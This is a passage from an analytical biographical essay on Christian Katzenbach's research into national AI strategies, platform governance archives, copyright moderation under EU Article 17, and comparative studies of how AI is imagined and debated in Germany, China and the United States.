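The article, whose subtitle refers to "performative politics", makes its most ambitious claim about lock-in, the point at which past promises and investments make a chosen path hard to leave. Governments pay for research centres, set standards and support companies, and these centres and companies then have staff and customers. A city that had rebuilt its streets for self-driving cars, for instance, would not easily go back. Politicians who have promised great things must also deliver them or lose face. Bareis and Katzenbach quote earlier research on how an option can become a promise, then a requirement and finally a necessity.

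All their evidence for this comes from the documents. They did not trace any funding from a strategy to a laboratory, or show that a government had found it hard to change course. In the 2019 interview, Katzenbach had called the effect of the strategies' framings on policy "hard to evaluate for now" and had found most of the papers rather thin on concrete measures. Two years later, they wrote of "massive resources and investments" in the abstract. They were more cautious in the article itself, writing that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road".

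Showing that the talk mattered would require knowing what governments would have done without it. Bareis and Katzenbach note in their introduction that companies were already rushing into AI, so governments might have funded the same research anyway and used the strategies to announce it. The American case is also some evidence against lock-in. Bareis and Katzenbach note that the Trump administration took a substantially different line on AI from its predecessor, which suggests that a new government can drop a national vision fairly easily. The talk of competition lasted longer, since Biden's officials also tied prosperity to technological leadership. If anything has locked in, it may be this shared story more than the four national visions, although Bareis and Katzenbach expect each country to become attached to its own path.

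In a later study, *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) read 22 strategies from 21 European countries, more than a thousand pages in all. They found the same shared story, with governments describing AI as an unavoidable change and a global race. They also found that the strategies repeatedly combine hope with fear, for example by promising citizens more free time and then warning that the country is falling behind. The study is not a fully independent check, because both articles received money from the same Norwegian research project. It also leaves the four national visions largely untested, because it excludes China and the United States and deliberately plays down differences between countries.

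Bucher and colleagues interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers observed three drafting processes for such documents over six months. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action", and another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. This is evidence that the drafters wanted their words to have effects, whereas the earlier article relied on inference. Bucher and colleagues did not trace effects either, so whether the words succeeded remains open. They also suggest that governments may repeat a familiar story because it exposes them to less criticism. If so, the similarity would reveal more about how officials write strategies than about where AI policy is going.

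Other researchers have taken the approach beyond governments. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts on the risks of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to develop faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on present harms to marginalised groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy, and repeat the lock-in argument. They admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

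One text for each camp is a narrow basis. "Deterministic" is also an odd word for people who say that disaster will come unless governments act, since they are warning of something they think can be prevented. Whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right depends on how advanced AI systems would behave, and an analysis of its rhetoric cannot settle that. DAIR's position is close to what Katzenbach had missed in 2019, because it insists that people may refuse to build a harmful system even when they could build it.

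### The hype in hindsight

In the 2019 interview, Katzenbach called AI "severely over-hyped" and said the hype created a myth of human intelligence and empathy that AI was "simply not able to deliver". The 2021 article likewise calls recent advances "severely hyped". This description was defensible for the systems of the time but wrong about the intelligence of later ones. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results don't settle whether a machine can have empathy.

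The misjudgement weakens the article's criticism that governments fed the hype instead of soberly assessing risks and potentials. Bareis and Katzenbach treated the Chinese plan's prediction that AI would "profoundly change human society and life" as a way of making AI look inevitable, but it now also looks like a reasonable forecast. They had adopted the view that a myth is neither true nor false and that one should ask why people need it. That question is useful, but it cannot distinguish a government that is promoting an unrealistic vision from one that has correctly anticipated a change.

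Several of his other claims do not depend on the hype. A technology can be very powerful without being inevitable in every court or school. In *Busted*, Katzenbach wrote that "AI will fix this" would mislead people even if AI perfectly met its makers' criteria, because those criteria would still be in dispute. A country can also become locked in to a technology that works, although it then has less reason to regret it. The case for keeping some areas free of AI has become more urgent, since in 2019 AI was often not good enough for anyone to want to use it there.

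## Professor in Bremen: platform policies and disputes over AI (2021–2026)

Katzenbach became a professor at the University of Bremen in 2021. HIIG gives September as the start date, although an article he published in July already named Bremen as his university. His chair is in communication and media studies, with a focus on media governance and platform economics. At ZeMKI, the university's Centre for Media, Communication and Information Research, he heads the lab "Platform Governance, Media, and Technology". He also directs the master's programme Digital Media and Society and remains an associated researcher at HIIG.

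In 2024 he was a visiting professor at the London School of Economics, where, according to LSE, he was to work with the media scholar Jean-Christophe Plantin. He is also an affiliate of the Centre of Governance and Human Rights at Cambridge, which lists him as a collaborator on its research theme "Global Experiences of Algorithmic Governance".

### An archive of platform rules

Katzenbach pointed out in 2018 that a platform can rewrite its rules as often as it likes. This also makes the rules hard to study, because companies usually take down the old version when they publish a new one. The Platform Governance Archive collects successive versions of documents such as Facebook's community guidelines and YouTube's terms of service. A researcher can use such a collection to look up which terms applied on the day the student uploaded her dance clip and whether they mentioned automated checks.

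Katzenbach built the archive with João Carlos Magalhães, Adrian Kopps, Tom Sühr and Larissa Wunderlich, and they released it at HIIG in 2021. Dennis Redeker joined them to write the paper that ZeMKI published in 2023, which describes the first version of the dataset.

The group used such long series of documents in its conference talks. In 2022 Magalhães, Katzenbach, Kopps and Sühr presented an analysis of how fifteen platforms had changed their copyright rules and moderation over ten years. Its title referred to "complexification and concentration in platform power". Another talk that year compared the platforms' handling of targeted advertising with public and political debate up to the 2021 German election. In 2024 Katzenbach, Kopps, Daria Dergacheva and others traced policies on misinformation from the platforms' beginnings to the present.

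But published policies are only part of how a platform governs. Facebook could keep its hate speech clause word for word and still delete twice as many posts by lowering the score at which its software removes them. In the terms of Katzenbach's thesis, the archive is excellent for the regulative perspective but much less useful for the technological one.

### Copyright after Article 17

For a long time, YouTube checked uploads for copyright infringement voluntarily. Under the older European rules, a platform was generally not liable for its users' infringements if it removed them after a complaint. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms liable for what users upload. A platform without a licence has to show that it made its best efforts to get one and to keep out works that rights holders had identified.

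The same article protects quotation and parody, which matching programs are bad at recognising. The two duties conflict, and YouTube probably faces more pressure to block clips than to leave them online. A record company may sue if the student's clip wrongly stays up, but a student whose clip is wrongly blocked will probably just complain and film another.

Dergacheva, a researcher in Bremen, and Katzenbach examined the effect of Article 17 of the EU copyright directive on YouTube in *Mandate to overblock?* (2023). In a companion paper they asked how creators in the EU experience copyright moderation. Its title, "We Learn Through Mistakes", suggests that creators learn the rules by breaking them. A year later Katzenbach and Dergacheva reviewed copyright moderation in the EU with the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais and five other colleagues, and the review ended with policy recommendations.

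Researchers need both kinds of study because the effect of Article 17 is hard to isolate. YouTube had been running Content ID for more than a decade before the law took effect, and a video that the software blocks at upload leaves no public trace. Creators may also stop using songs that they have learned cause trouble. A fall in the number of blocked videos could therefore mean that the platform has become more tolerant or that its users have become more timid, and researchers can find out which only by asking the creators.

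### How AI became normal

Katzenbach did most of his work on AI in these years in two large projects. The first, Shaping AI, ran from February 2021 to January 2024 in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to HIIG's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, the national research foundations funded it with €1.7 million. HIIG's partners were Sciences Po in Paris, the University of Warwick, and two institutions in Montreal.

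The researchers wanted to know how AI became part of society in the decade from 2012, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off. In each country they studied news coverage, social media, government papers and scientific publications. They also invited outsiders to challenge their results. The Shaping AI team reports that about 35 British experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts attended one workshop, where they worked in small groups on dossiers about individual controversies.

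The final summary in *Shaping 21st Century AI*, published by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reports three trends. Early coverage and policy treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity. Policymakers and civil society groups then began to discuss particular uses, such as facial recognition and predictive analytics, and connected them with discrimination and corporate power. Towards the end, as generative AI spread, technology companies themselves began to discuss the controversies and presented their own role as central, even in criticism. The researchers feared that this would further marginalise critics in journalism, universities and activism.

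That companies gain from such talk is plausible, but a company can profit from warning of a risk that is nonetheless real.

For the German part of the project, Katzenbach, Anna Jobin, Laura Liebig and Licinia Güttel studied the AI policies of Germany's federal states and then those of the federal government. In *Situating AI policy* (2024), Liebig, Jobin and colleagues analysed policy documents and interviewed experts. They found that AI arrived late in federal politics but then quickly gained a powerful institutional position. The government concentrated on funding research and supporting industry, and did much less about inequality, discrimination or economic power.

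Liebig and colleagues argue that German policy avoided controversy by making AI normal in two ways. Policymakers took it for granted that AI would enter every part of society, and they dealt with it through their usual routines and institutions. The first is more worrying, because a ministry that asks how schools should use AI has already skipped the question of whether they should. Using existing institutions is less obviously an evasion, since a data protection authority may be the right body to deal with a data protection problem.

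The study gives the lock-in argument of 2021 a little more support, because institutions and funding programmes are harder to drop than slogans.

### Who talks about AI

The second project, Imaginaries of AI, compared China, Germany and the United States. Katzenbach led the German side, and the communication scholar Mike Schäfer was among his partners in Zurich. The researchers started from the observation, in ZeMKI's *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, that people use the term "AI" vaguely and that their interests and political surroundings affect how they understand it.

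For one part of the project, the team studied who dominated the debate on Twitter between 2012 and 2021. They used network analysis to find the hundred leading accounts for each year and language, then classified them by hand, a method described in *Negotiating the future of AI*, the thesis of Richter (2026), a doctoral researcher in Katzenbach's lab. Private individuals were fairly prominent at first, and businesses became more prominent later. From about 2019, more politicians and campaign groups joined in. Businesses were more dominant in the United States than in Germany throughout the period.

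Katzenbach discussed these results in *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*, an interview for the University of Bremen's magazine. He rejected the common view that technology drives events while politics and public debate only react, calling it a grave misunderstanding. In his view, public perception helps determine how far politicians restrict a technology and how it develops in practice. This is his clearest public position from these years, and it repeats what he had argued about media governance since 2009.

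His explanation of the Twitter data is slightly at odds with the idea that debate shapes technology. He attributed the early dominance of business to new products and technical developments, such as the prospect of self-driving cars, which means the debate was reacting to technology. Presumably he thinks each influences the other. The Twitter study can only show technology's influence on debate, since it follows the debate and not what engineers or legislators did afterwards.

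The project also covered the press. ZeMKI's *New Publication about the Discursive Order of AI* (2026) summarises a study by Jing Zeng, Daniela Mahl, Schäfer, Saba Rebecca Brause and Katzenbach of 18,746 news articles published in the three countries between 2012 and 2024. Coverage differed between the countries but showed common trends, and the coverage in each country also took account of the others. The researchers call this combination a "global discursive order".

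### Visions in three countries

To compare visions of AI across newspapers, tweets and interviews, the researchers needed a definition that would work for all three sources. Sheila Jasanoff's concept of sociotechnical imaginaries covers only visions of desirable futures that are already "institutionally stabilised". It is hard to apply to an ongoing argument, in which hardly anything is stable and many people describe futures they want to prevent.

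Brause, Schäfer, Katzenbach and colleagues therefore proposed a framework in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (2025), using AI as the test case. They define imaginaries in public communication as "publicly constructed visions of (un)desirable socio-technical futures", which can guide action, attract resources and help bring about or prevent those futures. To apply the framework, a researcher asks six questions about a text: who is promoting the vision, what kind of AI it concerns, what is supposed to happen, whether that would be good, where and when it would happen, and what would follow.

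The definition lets researchers study warnings alongside promises. It also no longer requires a vision to be widely shared or backed by an institution. This risks counting almost any public statement about the future as a vision, so researchers would need further evidence to show which visions matter.

In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) applied the framework to 40 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, conducted in 2022 and 2023. Eighteen interviewees worked in the United States, twelve in Germany and ten in China. The researchers coded each interview by the six questions, wrote a memo on it, and then looked for each country's dominant visions.

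The idea that countries are in a race over AI appeared in Germany, the United States and China, but the goal of the race differed. German interviewees spoke of sovereignty and hoped that European AI rules would become a model for the world, as European privacy law had. In the United States the goal was global dominance. One interviewee said that describing the race in economic terms was so popular in Washington because policymakers mostly don't understand the language of technology but are comfortable with the language of economists. In China the race was a matter of national pride, mixed with a good deal of worry.

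The authors found that people in all three countries feared they were losing. Americans worried about China. Chinese interviewees envied OpenAI and complained that their own industry was impatient and chased whatever the government or investors currently favoured. "Last year, it was the metaverse; this year, it's LLMs", one of them remarked. Some also idealised European data protection law, which German industry tended to see as a burden. The authors call this an "AI imposter syndrome". Companies in each country can point to the others when they ask for money or lighter rules.

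Some of the pessimism in China now looks mistaken. By late 2026, Chinese companies were making the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though these were still some months behind the leading American systems.

The 2021 article found the story of a race in government documents. The interviews show that people outside government knew the story well and often disliked it. In Germany and the United States, many academics, campaigners and journalists preferred to describe AI as a tool under human control. "A hammer does nothing", said one American, who objected to sentences that begin with "AI will". German industry groups wanted cooperation across borders, while the large American companies presented AI as the key technology of the future, with themselves at the centre of regulating it. Among themselves, staff at those companies talked about particular models and functions,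 and they used the word "AI" mainly in public.

In China, interviewees more often described AI as a trustworthy solution to many problems, from crime to unequal access to loans. One explained that people there worried less about privacy because they could see the benefits but had to imagine the harm.

Richter and colleagues are warmer towards the "tool" vision than towards the others, and associate it with realistic expectations. But by their own definition it is an imaginary too, with its own promoters and purposes. The hammer is also a worse comparison than it was in 2023, because a hammer needs somebody to swing it each time, while AI agents now work through long tasks and make many decisions that nobody has specifically approved. People remain responsible for setting them to work, which was the interviewee's main point.

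The article lists government among the sectors it covers and attributes visions to the German and American governments, but the breakdown in Richter's thesis assigns all 40 interviews to industry, universities, the media or campaign groups. What the study reports about governments therefore seems to come largely from people who deal with them. In China, the researchers interviewed only academics and people from industry, because few independent groups work on AI there and the journalists they approached declined. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the comparison. The limitation matters most for the finding that Chinese visions closely follow party policy, since the people most likely to disagree were missing or had reason to be careful.

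The article, which Katzenbach co-wrote, ends with a political demand that researchers help find visions of AI that serve the public interest, "even against powerful corporate and governmental interests".

### How companies hedge

In *Strategising imaginaries*, another article from the project, Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025) examined how companies use such visions. They analysed documents issued between 2017 and 2023 by companies based in China, Germany and the United States. They found that companies relied on phrases such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good", and built networks with other organisations around them. They call this "hedging". A company that expects regulation but doesn't know what form it will take can commit to responsibility in general and then influence how responsibility is defined.

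An earlier version of the argument went further. In the abstract for *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), a Max Planck Institute for the History of Science talk in Berlin, the three researchers argue that these visions shape public policies which "ultimately serve corporate interests". Company documents are good evidence of what companies want, but showing that they got it would require comparing their proposals with the laws that followed, and asking whether a rule that suits a company might also suit the public. Corporate and public interests can be hard to separate, as when larger companies, according to a German interviewee in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, supported regulation partly because they could afford to comply with it.

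### From deep to wide controversies

Katzenbach, Jobin, the sociologist Noortje Marres and Anders Kristian Munk edited a special issue of *Big Data & Society* on controversy over AI. Governments make it harder to see what people are arguing about when they treat AI as normal, and so do companies when they hedge. According to *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), from Human-IST, Jobin's institute in Fribourg, the editors want researchers to connect public controversies with the frictions and political tensions they may reveal or hide. Controversy can open up a technology to democratic debate, but it can also limit who can take part.

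The fullest test of this idea is the Shaping AI project's survey of experts, reported in *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026). Between 2021 and 2023, the researchers asked experts online in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada which controversies about AI had been the most important between 2012 and 2022, including ones that others might have overlooked. They counted as an expert anyone with experience of the issue who was willing to debate it seriously.

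Many of the answers described what the researchers call "AI frictions", where a system causes demonstrable trouble in a particular place, rather than controversies in the usual sociological sense, where experts disagree in public. A case from Wales is an example, with an identifiable system, an identifiable user and someone who could say what the system had done to him. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, objected that the police had scanned his face in the street, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully.

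The other large group of answers concerned generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers mapped which topics respondents linked with which kinds of trouble. They found that frictions had lasting connections with a few topics, while generative AI was weakly connected with a great many. As disputes over generative AI grew and frictions declined, public debate moved from "deep" to "wide" controversies.

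Poletti and colleagues see this as a problem for democracy. Deep controversies tend to involve organised groups with a definite stake, who can demand a remedy from a particular authority. Wide controversies concern everybody, so it is less clear who should speak for those affected or whom they should hold to account.

The distinction is useful, but the timing of the consultation makes the shift look more permanent than it may be. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at the very end of the decade that respondents were asked about. Opposition, court cases and expert knowledge had built up around facial recognition over years. ChatGPT had been in public use for only a few months, so its connections to anything could hardly have been more than thin, and some may have strengthened since. A wide controversy also need not be shallow. If a technology affects schools, offices and elections at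 once, a debate confined to one of them would miss much of what is at stake.

### Rules for machines that communicate

Generative AI also brought Katzenbach's two subjects together. Before ChatGPT appeared, he and nine colleagues led by the Bremen media scholar Andreas Hepp had begun writing about "communicative AI", systems that take part in human communication, such as chatbots and voice assistants. In a second article, published in 2023, they identified three features of such systems: people build them for communication, they are part of larger digital infrastructures, and they are closely tied to what people do every day. Because of the last two features, researchers cannot study a chatbot as if it were a single machine talking to a single person.

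This work led to ComAI, a research group that the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2024. According to the DFG, one of its projects studies the pioneers who imagine and try out communicative AI, from the early days at Stanford and MIT to OpenAI and the German company Aleph Alpha. Katzenbach's own project studies the rules that companies set for it.

He can apply much of the platform research to this, but the object of study has changed. YouTube's rules apply to videos made by other people. A company that runs a chatbot also has to decide what its own product will say. It does this partly through published policies and partly through training, where outsiders can see much less. If the student asks a chatbot whether she may use forty seconds of a hit song, the company influences the answer before she uploads anything.
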